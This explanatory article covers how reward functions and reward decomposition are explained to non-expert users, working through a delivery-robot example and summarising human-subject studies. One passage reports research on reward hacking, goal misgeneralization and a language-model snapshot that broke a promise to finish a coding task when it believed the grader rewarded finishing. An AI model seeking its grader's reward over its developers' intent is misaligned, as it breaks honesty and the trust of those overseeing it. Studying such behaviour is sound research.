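# Explaining reward functions and reward decomposition to non-expert users

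## What a reward function is and why it needs explaining

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to make the total reward over time as large as possible. The rule that assigns the reward is the reward function. Because the agent learns its behaviour from this rule, one way to explain the agent to people who work beside it or ride in it is to tell them what it is rewarded for, instead of describing what it does. Most of these people are non-experts, meaning they have no training in AI.

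Researchers have used reward decomposition less often than other kinds of explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorted a sample of 49 papers by which part of the agent each one explains. Only four explained an agent by breaking up its reward, while far more explained what the agent was responding to when it chose a single action.

### A delivery robot

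A robot carries parcels around an office building. Its state is its situation at a given moment, including its position, speed, remaining charge and the type of floor under its wheels. In each state it can take certain actions, such as turning left or speeding up, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose one. The owners want quick deliveries, a battery that lasts, and no scratches on the wooden floor of the entrance hall. They can't have all of these at once, so the reward function has to specify how much of one is worth giving up for another.

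The simplest way to write such a rule is R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of features, which are measurable aspects of the state s, and w is a list of weights, one number per feature, saying how much each counts. The dot means: multiply every feature by its weight and add up the results. For the robot, let the rule be

R(s) = −1 × (time steps) − 0.5 × (units of battery used) − 3 × (steps on wood)

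Every term is a cost, so the robot does best by getting the parcel delivered and ending the run. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, use the same form for self-driving cars and point out that it costs no generality, because a feature can be as complicated as one likes. (That is true, but it moves the difficulty into the features, and a complicated feature is hard to explain.)

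The robot now reaches a junction with three options. It can go slowly along a stone corridor, which takes 12 steps and 12 units of battery, for a total of −18. It can take the same corridor at full speed, which takes 6 steps but 36 units of battery, for −24. Or it can go slowly through the entrance hall, which takes 6 steps, 4 of them on wood, and 6 units of battery, for −21. Each total is a Q-value, the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The slow corridor has the highest Q-value, so the robot takes it. If the owners tripled the weight on time, the totals would become −42, −36 and −33, and the robot would drive across the wood.

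Most systems also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a scratch ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a scratch now. The sums above use a γ of 1, which means no discounting. In a real system, γ is part of the objective, and users who see only a list of features and weights may not realize that the agent hardly counts distant damage.

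### Rewards learned from people

If the reward for wood were −2 instead of −3, the hall route would total −17 and the robot would take it. Few owners could say in advance which number matches what they want. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task where people find it hard to write down how to trade one aim against another, but can demonstrate what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such demonstrations to infer which reward function would make the observed behaviour the best choice.

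Another source is comparisons. A person looks at two routes and picks the better one, and the program assumes that the choice follows the total rewards G₁ and G₂ with some noise:

P(person picks route 1) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

The number β measures how reliably people pick the better route. With β at 1, somebody who shared the robot's original weights would choose the slow corridor (−18) over the hall (−21) about 95% of the time. To learn the weights, a program starts with people's choices and adjusts the weights until the predicted percentages fit those choices. Developers of language models do much the same with a neural network in place of the weights and call the result a reward model.

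Either way, the program has to assume something about the people it learns from, usually that they understand the environment correctly. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested what happens when people don't. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan a cartoon elf's path to a cookie past a field of holes. Everyone had the same goal, but a randomly chosen half read that the ground was stable and the rest read that it was slippery near the edges. Those who read the warning favoured paths further from the holes, whether they were choosing between two paths, correcting one, or placing obstacles to block one. Their ratings of how likely the elf was to slip accounted for part of the difference. A program that assumes everyone knows the true condition of the ground would attribute the detours to a preference for long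 routes. Similarly, office staff who wrongly believe that the robot scratches wood would teach it a penalty for wood, and an explanation of the learned reward function would accurately report that penalty even though it rests on a mistake.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even perfect data on behaviour do not determine the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and that set can be infinite. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the causes of this ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since no action is then worse than another, and doubling every weight in a reward function changes no decision. These ambiguities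 do little harm. The harmful kind arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some situations, but not in any that were observed.

The delivery robot example illustrates this. Suppose the entrance hall's floor is all wood and no other floor in the building is wooden. The rule above is the wood reward. An alternative, the hall reward, has the same penalties for time and battery but takes off 3 points for each step in the entrance hall, whatever the floor. The firm then moves to a new building, where the hall floor is stone and the library floor is parquet. The robot goes slowly on all four routes and uses one unit of battery per step.

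| Route | Steps | Steps on wood | Steps in hall | Total, wood reward | Total, hall reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old building, corridor | 12 | 0 | 0 | −18 | −18 |
| Old building, hall | 6 | 4 | 4 | −21 | −21 |
| New building, hall | 8 | 0 | 4 | −12 | −24 |
| New building, library | 10 | 5 | 0 | −30 | −15 |

In the old building, the two rewards give every route the same total, so no number of demonstrations or comparisons from there can tell them apart. In the new building, the wood reward sends the robot through the hall, while the hall reward sends it over the library parquet.

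In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward each kind of data leaves when data is unlimited. Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment where it learned, because the reward functions that still fit the data mostly lead to the same behaviour there. Abbeel and Ng's method relies on this. It may never recover the expert's reward, but it performs nearly as well as the expert when judged by that reward. Skalse and colleagues note that if the agent moves to an environment with very different situations, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases. They also prove that much smaller changes can remove any guarantee.

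The obvious remedy is to watch the same agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh tried this in simulation, on a ten-by-ten grid where the largest reward was 10. Even the best estimate from a single layout of walls was wrong by more than 5 on some square. Their method chooses new layouts to expose the remaining differences, so it needs an experimenter who can rearrange the environment, which the owner of an office building mostly can't do. The problem remains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which adds constraints to exclude uninformative rewards but still has to pick one from the many that may be left.

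### Reward, estimates and the goal in fact pursued

So far the robot has behaved exactly as its reward function specifies, but trained agents often don't. It therefore matters whether an explanation describes the reward function, the agent's own estimates of future reward, or the goal the agent pursues in practice.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent whose reward, estimates of future reward and behaviour each corresponded to a different goal. The agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The critic, the part of the agent that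 estimates future reward, gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Finally, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but all 114 times the agent got there, it ran straight through and kept moving right.

An accurate explanation of the agent's reward, the critic's estimates or the goal the agent pursued would have misled people about the other two. People correctly told that the agent gets ten points for the coin would wrongly expect it to go there. A chart of the critic's estimates would suggest that the agent will stop at the wall. Somebody who only watched the agent run would reasonably conclude that its designers had rewarded running right. Even "move right" is a hypothesis that fits the behaviour better than the alternatives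 the researchers tested, so the pursued goal has the same ambiguity as any reward inferred from behaviour.

The distinction matters in practice because explanations described as explaining rewards often show something else. Milani and colleagues found that most work on reward decomposition presents Q-values in readable form. A Q-value depends not only on the reward but also on the agent's predictions and later behavior. If the delivery robot gives the library route a low Q-value, the cause may be a penalty for parquet or the robot's tendency to get lost among the shelves.

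It also limits which faults an explanation can expose. A reward is misspecified if maximizing it leads to behaviour that designers or users don't want, and an agent that scores well on such a reward while doing badly by the true standard is reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, in which the deployed agent pursues a goal at odds with the one that its training encoded. Reading the reward function can reveal a misspecified reward but not goal misgeneralization, because the reward function may be good even when the agent has learned the wrong goal. For example, a delivery robot trained on the wood reward only in the old building may have learned to stay out of halls. Its owners would approve of "minus three per step on wood", but the robot would still scratch the library floor.

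*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can teach an agent the wrong goal whenever situations that separate it from the intended goal are rare enough, because the agent then loses so little reward that it still counts as nearly optimal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by using an adversary to find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, though some of their agents still learned the wrong goal.

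Language models have the same problem in a less visible form. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it believes its automated grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on invented documents describing opposite grader preferences. A late training snapshot of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke an explicit promise to finish a coding task 87% of the time after training on documents saying the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after training on documents saying it rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both snapshots came from the same training run, so nobody could have learned how differently they would respond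 from a description of the reward used in that run.

### For and against explaining the objective

The main reason to explain a system's objective is that it helps people predict what the system will do in situations they haven't seen. Huang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety far above speed will expect this, even on a road where nobody has watched the car before. Learning the car's priorities from observation alone can take a long time, because cars with different priorities behave the same way in many situations. On an empty highway, for example, a reckless car and a cautious one both keep to their lane at the speed limit. Huang and colleagues ask only that passengers have a feel for the trade-offs, not that they be able to write down the equation.

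Some mistakes are also easiest to see in the objective. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. In its chess example, an agent that gets points for taking pieces may find a way to take them even if it loses the game. Someone who knows chess can spot that flaw in the rule before the agent plays.

Against this, Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, list several ways in which a complete and correct statement of the reward can fail its reader. There may be too many features to hold in mind, or the features may mean nothing to a person. And people who understand every feature and weight may still be unable to turn them into a plan. I know of no way around this last difficulty that is specific to reward; it

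 is the gap between knowing how a Rubik's cube works and being able to solve one, a comparison that *Finite Markov Decision Processes* applies to agents that know their environment completely and still find the task hard. To predict the delivery robot's route from its three weights, a person also needs the length of each corridor, the battery drain at each speed, and the patience to do the sums. Even then the prediction holds only if the robot is good at maximizing its reward and pursues the goal its designers rewarded.

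### Naming, predicting and judging

Whether an explanation works therefore depends on what people have to do with it. The easiest task is naming the agent's priorities. For example, the robot's reward depends on time, battery and wood, and the penalty for a step on wood is three times the penalty for a step of time. Someone who has just read the weights can name these priorities from memory.

Predicting the agent's actions is harder, because a person has to apply the priorities to a particular junction and work out that the robot will take the slow corridor.

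Judging that the objective is wrong is usually harder still, because the explanation doesn't contain the standard to judge by. People have to bring their own idea of what the robot should do, imagine situations where its reward leads to something else, and notice what the list of features leaves out. With the hall reward, a user could name all the priorities and predict every route in the old building correctly, but still miss the fault unless they thought of a building with wood somewhere other than the hall. The reward also omits any penalty for parking in front of a fire door, and a reader could learn the three listed features perfectly without noticing. This order of difficulty isn't strict, though. The chess player who objects to points for captured pieces has judged the objective without predicting any particular move.

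Sanneman and Shah proposed four measures of how well people understand a robot's reward. In the first two, people describe in their own words what the robot is rewarded for, or pick the reward's features from a list and weight them. In the other two, people choose the best of several routes by the robot's standard, or produce the best route themselves and lose marks according to how much less reward it earns than the best possible route. All four compare a person's answer with the reward the robot actually has, so someone could get full marks and still see nothing wrong with a robot that is about to ruin the library floor.

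## Telling people the features and their weights

The simplest way to explain a reward function is to list its features with their weights. The delivery robot's owners could print its three penalties on a card: 1 point per time step, 0.5 per unit of battery and 3 per step on wood.

Sanneman and Shah class such a card as a feature-space explanation because it describes the reward through its features and weights. People then have to work out what behaviour those weights lead to. A policy-space explanation shows behaviour that the reward produces, such as a few of the robot's best routes, and people have to infer the weights from it. Chosen demonstrations are policy-space explanations. Reward bars, which chart an action's expected future reward with one bar for each reward component, fall between the two, since they name parts of the reward but only for a particular decision.

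### Full lists, partial lists and groups

A feature-space explanation doesn't have to be complete. Sanneman and Shah distinguish three types. A direct explanation, like the card, gives every feature and weight. A subset gives only some of them, and might mention only time and wood. An abstraction combines several features into a broader one, and could replace time and battery with "running costs".

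Direct explanations get longer as the reward function gains features. If the robot also had penalties for noise outside meeting rooms, sharp turns, waiting in doorways and twenty other things, few people would read the card to the end.

A subset of the features is shorter, but choosing it by dropping those with the smallest weights can badly mislead users. Battery has the smallest of the robot's three weights, but a user who knew only about time and wood would score the slow corridor at −12, the fast corridor at −6 and the hall at −18, and would expect the robot to take the corridor fast. In fact it goes slowly, because the fast run uses 36 units of battery, which adds a penalty of 18 points. A weight shows how much one unit of a feature matters, so its size depends on the unit. If the owners counted battery in tens of units, its weight would rise from 0.5 to 5 and battery would move from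 the bottom of the list to the top, with no change in what the robot does. A good subset therefore keeps the features that decide between the options the robot faces, and the weights alone don't show which those are.

Abstractions keep every feature in some form, but they hide differences within a group, and whoever names the group adds an interpretation. For example, the faulty hall reward penalizes steps in the entrance hall whatever the floor is made of. Its designers might well describe the penalty as "avoids damaging floors", since that was its purpose. Users would approve, and the robot would still scratch the library parquet. The plain wording, "3 points off for each step in the entrance hall", at least lets a reader ask why the hall matters and the floor doesn't.

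### Scoring what people understood

To compare explanations, researchers need to score what people understood from them. Later experiments mainly use two of the measures Sanneman and Shah proposed, one for features and one for behaviour.

Feature ranking compares the order in which a person ranks the features with the order of the true weights. It breaks each order into pairwise comparisons, such as "A counts for more than B", and computes

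FR = |W_H ∩ W_T| / |W_H ∪ W_T|

where W_H is the set of comparisons in the person's ranking and W_T the set in the true one. The numerator counts the comparisons that appear in both sets, and the denominator counts all the distinct comparisons that appear in either. Suppose the truth is A over B over C, and the person says A over C over B. The true set is A over B, A over C and B over C. The person's set is A over B, A over C and C over B. They share two comparisons out of four distinct ones, so the score is 0.5.

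A score of 0.5 may seem harsh for one swapped pair. With five features, each ranking contains ten comparisons, so swapping two neighbours would give a score of 9/11, or about 0.82. Scores for rewards with different numbers of features are therefore hard to compare. The problem of units also affects this measure. If the owners recount the battery in tens, a ranking that was correct before the change becomes wrong.

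Best demonstration ignores the weights and scores the route that the person thinks is best by the robot's standard:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ⁻))

Here R is the total true reward of a route, ξ_H is the person's route, ξ\* is the best possible route and ξ⁻ is the worst. The numerator is the regret, the reward lost by following the person's route instead of the best one. Dividing by the largest possible regret puts the score between 0 (the worst route) and 1 (a route as good as the best).

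Two imaginary users of the delivery robot show how far the measures can diverge. The first remembers the penalty for wood as 2 points instead of 3. This user still correctly ranks wood over time over battery, and so gets a feature ranking of 1. But a penalty of 2 makes the hall seem the best route. The hall's true total is −21, against −18 for the best of the three routes and −24 for the worst, so the best-demonstration score is 0.5. The second user has the right penalty for wood but swaps the other two weights, giving battery a penalty of 1 point and time 0.5, and so gets a feature ranking of 0.5. But with these weights the slow corridor totals −18, the hall −21 and the fast corridor −39, so the user still picks the right route and gets a best-demonstration score of 1.

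Scores from real people also show this distinction. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested the measures on people, and Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports the factor analysis that followed. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could account for a larger number of scores. This analysis found two. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour is. Knowing an agent's priorities and knowing what it will do are thus partly separate abilities, so a study that tests only the first can't establish that people have the second.

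### When close weights give bad behaviour

People who build systems that learn rewards face the same choice of measure when they test how well a robot has learned a user's weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed how researchers in human-robot interaction score such learning and found that most either compare the learned weights with the true ones or add up the true reward that the robot's behaviour earns. Either measure can be misleading about how good the behaviour is.

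Their example is a vehicle that plans smooth curves to a goal, with one penalty for the length of the path and another for jerky movement. The user weights the two equally, at 0.5 each. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4. Both estimates score 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the user's weights on a common measure based on the angle between two lists of weights. On a first route, where the best possible total is −5.84, estimate A leads to a path worth −5.92 and estimate B to one worth −6.36, so A is clearly better. When the goal moves, the best total is −3.39. Estimate B now leads to a path with exactly that total, and estimate A to one worth −3.56. A user comparing the weights would have had no hint that A and B would differ on the first route, and a user comparing the rewards on that route would have picked the worse estimate for the second.

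Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that there is no upper limit on the reward a robot may lose when the estimated weights differ from the true ones, even slightly. A high reward in one environment does not guarantee any particular reward in another.

Those are worst cases. To test more typical ones, they drew sets of 100 random weightings for three simulated problems (steering a small vehicle, driving a car on a road and serving drinks with a robot arm) and treated each weighting as an estimate of another. The correlation between similarity of weights and reward earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45, and individual correlations ranged from below zero to almost 1. Reward in one environment predicted reward in another better for the robot arm, with an average correlation of 0.80, than for the vehicle (0.44) or the car (0.48). Because the estimates were random, the errors of a real learning method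 or person could follow a different pattern.

The lesson also applies to explanations, because the arithmetic is the same whichever side is learning. Feature ranking is even coarser than the measures in the review, since it keeps only the order of the weights. The best demonstration measure depends on where people are tested. A user who mistook the wood reward for the hall reward would get full marks in the old office building. A test of understanding needs situations that people haven't seen, preferably ones where likely misunderstandings lead to different routes.

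Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward matches what a person wants. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how a person ranks several behaviours with how the reward function ranks them. This is closer to judging an objective than either feature ranking or best demonstration is. But it measures the fit between a reward and a person, so a low score doesn't mean that the person has noticed the problem.

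### How much detail people can use

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanation techniques in scenarios where the reward had more or fewer features. They measured participants' understanding and mental workload.

Direct information about the features and their weights was effective at every level of complexity, though people understood less and had to work harder as the number of features grew. Explanations that gave all or nearly all of the reward were associated with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything else except direct information. In the most complex scenarios, they were also associated with lower workload, and people rated them more favourably.

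So the case for an abstraction is that people understand the reward better from it than from the other shortcuts, and with less effort than the full list takes, though not better than from the full list itself. Whether to use one depends on the reader's circumstances. A safety inspector with a free afternoon should probably get all the weights, but a warehouse worker monitoring four robots might learn more from a short description than from a long one they don't finish.

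Besides the number of features, Sanneman's thesis experiments varied how many tasks people had to do at once while the explanation was on screen, and how many agents shared the work. The experiments showed the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions again looked promising, but the results also showed that they have to suit the domain, the context and the user. People gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents, and Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones. Where designers have the choice, changing the system in this way may be easier than changing the explanation.

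### Computing the groups

Somebody has to decide which features go together, and the earlier work relied on groups that the researchers had made by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tried to compute them instead. The information bottleneck is a method for compressing data while keeping whatever helps to predict one chosen quantity. It looks for the grouping Z that maximizes

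I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

X is the situation, for example a square on a grid, Y is the reward there, and Z is the group to which the square belongs. I(A;B) is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. The first term measures how much knowing the group reveals about the reward. The second, which Sanneman and colleagues call complexity, measures how much it reveals about the exact square, and so how much detail the explanation contains. β sets how heavily that detail is penalized.

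For example, suppose there are four squares, all equally likely to come up, and two are worth 1 point and two are worth nothing.

| Grouping | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) | Objective | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two groups, sorted by reward | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0 |
| Two groups, each mixing both rewards | 0 | 1 | −β | 0.25 |
| Every square separate | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2β | 0 |

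For any β between 0 and 1, grouping the squares by reward is the best option. Keeping every square separate requires a second bit and adds no information about the reward. Mixed groups are the worst option, since the reader has to learn which square belongs where and still can't predict the reward. When β is above 1, the penalty for detail is so large that the method puts all the squares into one group.

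The last column shows distortion, which Sanneman and colleagues used to measure an explanation's accuracy. It is the average squared error of the best guess at the reward by someone who knows only the group. They preferred it to the mutual information I(Y;Z) because mutual information doesn't account for some errors being worse than others. For example, mistaking a reward of 1 for −1 could send a robot over a cliff, while mistaking it for 0.9 would do almost no harm.

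They expected that people would understand less as distortion rose and would report more workload as complexity rose. To test the two separately, they needed explanations that were equally complex but differed in accuracy, so they also ran the method on irrelevant targets. On a grid, for instance, they had it group squares by column, which gave vertical stripes that had little to do with the reward.

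The first experiment used a grid of five by five squares, on which people had to find the most rewarding of the shortest paths from a start to a goal. In one version, which Sanneman and colleagues call the Manhattan grid, one square was worth 1 point and the value fell by 0.33 with every step away from it, down to −1. In the other, every square had a random value between −1 and 1. In the second experiment, the path ran across squares holding samples of 122 colours. In one version, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it. In the other, the researchers divided the range of blue into eight bands and gave the bands jumbled rewards, so two almost identical blues could have very different values. The irrelevant target was the amount of red.

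Participants saw each explanation as a heat map with one to eight regions, then ranked the squares or colours by importance, drew their best path and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Everyone did this twice, once for each version of the reward. Sanneman and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and stated no rule about participants' AI training. Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 completed the colour survey. The researchers excluded people who gave incomplete responses or failed attention checks, which left 45 in each analysis.

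| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant, p = 0.13) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant, p = 0.06) |
| Colours, jumbled reward | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant, p = 0.11) |

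The numbers are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and are significant at p < 0.001 unless noted. Feature-ranking scores fell as distortion rose in every case. Best-demonstration scores fell with distortion in the grid task but not in the colour task. Complexity and workload were correlated in the expected direction for all four rewards, but significantly for only one. When Sanneman and colleagues pooled the two versions of each task and accounted for some people reporting more workload than others regardless of task, complexity had a significant effect on workload in both tasks. Distortion still had no significant effect on the paths people drew in the colour task (p = 0.12).

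The very high correlations in the first column, such as −0.97, mainly reflect how much information each map contained, and they suggest that people read the maps with similar success. Participants saw only the groups, but the scoring used the underlying reward. Someone who read a map of vertical stripes perfectly would still score poorly, because the stripes left out most of what was being scored. According to the pooled results for the grids, a map with no distortion would lead to an average feature-ranking score of just 0.35 but a best-demonstration score of about 1. Feature ranking is therefore good here for comparing explanations, but a score of 0.35 doesn't mean that people understood a third of the reward.

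Sanneman and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure in the colour task. First, some people who had seen a completely uninformative map found the best path by luck, which blurs any relationship. Second, the heat map showed values on a colour chart, so people had to look up each sample there and apply its value to the path. On the grids, the heat map covered the squares they were walking on. The workload figures fit the second explanation. Even at zero complexity, the fitted workload was 156 in the colour task and 80 on the grids, while each extra bit of complexity added only 33 to 39. The tasks had different participants and differed in other ways, but on these figures the layout of an explanation may matter as much as the amount of detail in it.

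Feature ranking also followed distortion more closely for smooth rewards than for random or jumbled ones, which weakly suggests that smooth rewards are better suited to grouping. The difference was clear on the grids but small for the colours (−0.47 against −0.40).

Such explanations could mislead people trying to catch a wrong objective in two ways. First, readers can't tell from a map of neat stripes that it distorts the reward, so they may be confidently wrong. Second, the method forms its groups from a given collection of situations. In the delivery robot's old building, "on wood" and "in the hall" always occur together, so a single group for both has no distortion and less complexity than two. Merging them would be correct by the method's own standard, but the merged description would hide the one difference that matters after the move.

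Computing the groups also requires access to the reward function, and the exact version of the method becomes much slower as the number of situations grows. Sanneman and colleagues expect approximate versions to deal with the slowdown.

### Predicting from a reward and writing one

The grid and colour experiments compared ways of explaining a reward. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked whether it makes sense to show people rewards at all, rather than simply stating a goal. A goal here is a list of facts that must be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the exit". A reward is a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact is true. In one example, the robot gets 50 points if it ends the task while holding the suitcase.

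Fifteen people predicted behaviour from such statements in three small worlds: a robot moving a suitcase, a set of blocks to stack, and a self-driving car that had to pick up a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each world had six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance. For every statement, participants watched three videos and picked the one that matched. They were right 91% of the time with rewards and 93% with goals.

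Fifteen people each judged three worlds per format, giving 45 answers per format, so the difference between 91% and 93% is one correct answer (41 versus 42). Guessing would have produced about 15 correct answers, so the study does show that most people could use a stated reward to make an easy prediction. It can't show that rewards are as easy to interpret as goals. Even if all 45 answers were independent, which they aren't because each person gave three, the results would be compatible with an advantage of more than ten percentage points for goals. Both scores were also so close to the maximum that any difference would have had little room to appear. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that more complex tasks may cause difficulties that these didn't.

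The participants weren't all complete novices either. Rani and colleagues wanted to study people without AI expertise and recruited native English speakers through Prolific, but four of the 15 had taken a course in AI.

Most participants disliked working with rewards even though they did it well. Thirteen of the 15 found it easier to make predictions from goals, and 12 found goals more intuitive. Participants reported slightly more effort with rewards. They also took slightly longer (91 seconds against 83), though that difference could easily be due to chance. So, at least in tasks this simple, people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to how well they can use it.

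A separate group of 15 people watched a video of the robot's behaviour and had to write a goal or a reward that would produce it. Rani and colleagues checked each reward by computing the best behaviour under it and comparing that with the video. Only 47% of the rewards passed, whereas 91% of the first group's predictions were correct. Part of this gap comes from the format, because picking one of three videos is far easier than filling in a table with a few dozen cells. But the gap also fits the general pattern that following somebody else's reward function is easier than producing one's own.

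Even fewer of the goals were correct, at 18%. People usually went wrong by describing the whole process instead of the final state. After seeing the robot pick up a suitcase and put it down again, they would list "the robot is holding the suitcase" among the facts to achieve, although it was no longer true when the video stopped. A table of points can include such intermediate steps, unlike a list of final facts. When Rani and colleagues ran the task again with five new people and videos that highlighted which facts had stopped being true, 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. In another version, 15 people gave points for facts without reference to actions, and 67% of the answers were correct in both formats. The original advantage of rewards over goals therefore seems to come more from the videos and the form of the table than from rewards as such.

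People also took longer to write rewards than goals (149 seconds on average, compared with 82) and rated writing rewards as more mentally demanding (12.7, compared with 9.4, on a scale from 0 to 20).

Participants more often put too much into their specifications than too little, contrary to what Rani and colleagues had expected. Of the 21 correct rewards in the main experiment, 16 gave points for more than was necessary, which may stop a robot from finding a better solution. Four others had a more dangerous fault: they made another behaviour optimal as well as the one in the video. An agent trained on one of those four could earn the same number of points by doing what the participant had in mind or by doing something the participant had never considered.

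## Splitting a reward into named components

Reward decomposition saves people much of the work of figuring out how an agent will behave from its reward weights. For each action the agent could take, it shows the agent's estimate of each kind of future reward, such as the points it will lose for using battery or driving over wood.

To make this possible, designers keep the reward as several named components instead of adding them into one number before the agent receives it. In symbols,

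R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where R_c is the reward of type c for taking action a in state s, and Q_c is the total future reward of that type. The second line follows from the first because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the parts depend on one another. There is one condition: every Q_c has to assume the same later behaviour.

For the delivery robot at its first junction, the components are time, battery and wood.

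| Option | Time | Battery | Wood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow corridor | −12 | −6 | 0 | −18 |
| Fast corridor | −6 | −18 | 0 | −24 |
| Hall | −6 | −3 | −12 | −21 |

The components show why the slow corridor is best, which the totals alone do not. The hall would save 6 points on time and 3 on battery but lose 12 on wood. Each row can be charted as a set of reward bars. Unlike weights, the bars don't depend on the units the owners use for battery.

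Requiring components to add up to the total reward still leaves designers a lot of freedom. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that components, like features, can be arbitrarily complex, and that many environments already compute their reward as a sum. In those environments, designers only have to keep the individual terms.

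Researchers split rewards into components before they used the technique for explanation. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a complex agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function, and had a central arbitrator pick the action with the highest sum of Q-values. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward to speed up learning. In one of their tasks, an agent had to eat five fruits placed among ten possible locations on a grid. They made each location a separate component, because predicting whether the agent will eat one particular fruit is easier than predicting its whole route. Their agent learned clearly faster than a standard one, and the same approach beat human players at the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

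*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) applied reward decomposition to explanation. It was written for programmers who let reinforcement learning make some of a program's choices and want to know why it made them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) found that earlier methods of learning the components could produce false explanations, and proposed a method that doesn't.

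### Three ways to learn the components

An agent rarely knows its Q-values in advance. It starts with guesses and corrects them as it goes. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives rewards r_c and arrives in a new state s′. It then moves each estimate Q_c(s, a) part of the way towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted future reward it expects from s′ onwards. That second part depends on a′, the action the agent will supposedly take next. Three algorithms differ only in how they choose a′.

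Suppose the delivery robot reaches a landing with a parcel on board and a low battery. It can deliver the parcel upstairs for 10 points of parcel reward, or return to its dock for 8 points of charge reward. Either choice ends the run. The table shows each algorithm's undiscounted estimates for the step that brings the robot to the landing.

| Algorithm | Assumed next action | Parcel | Charge | Total |
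|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Whatever is best for each component | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| drSARSA | Whatever the robot does while exploring (here it docks one time in ten) | 9 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| drQ | Whatever is best overall | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Once trained, the robot will deliver the parcel and earn 10 points for it and nothing for charge. Only drQ gives those numbers.

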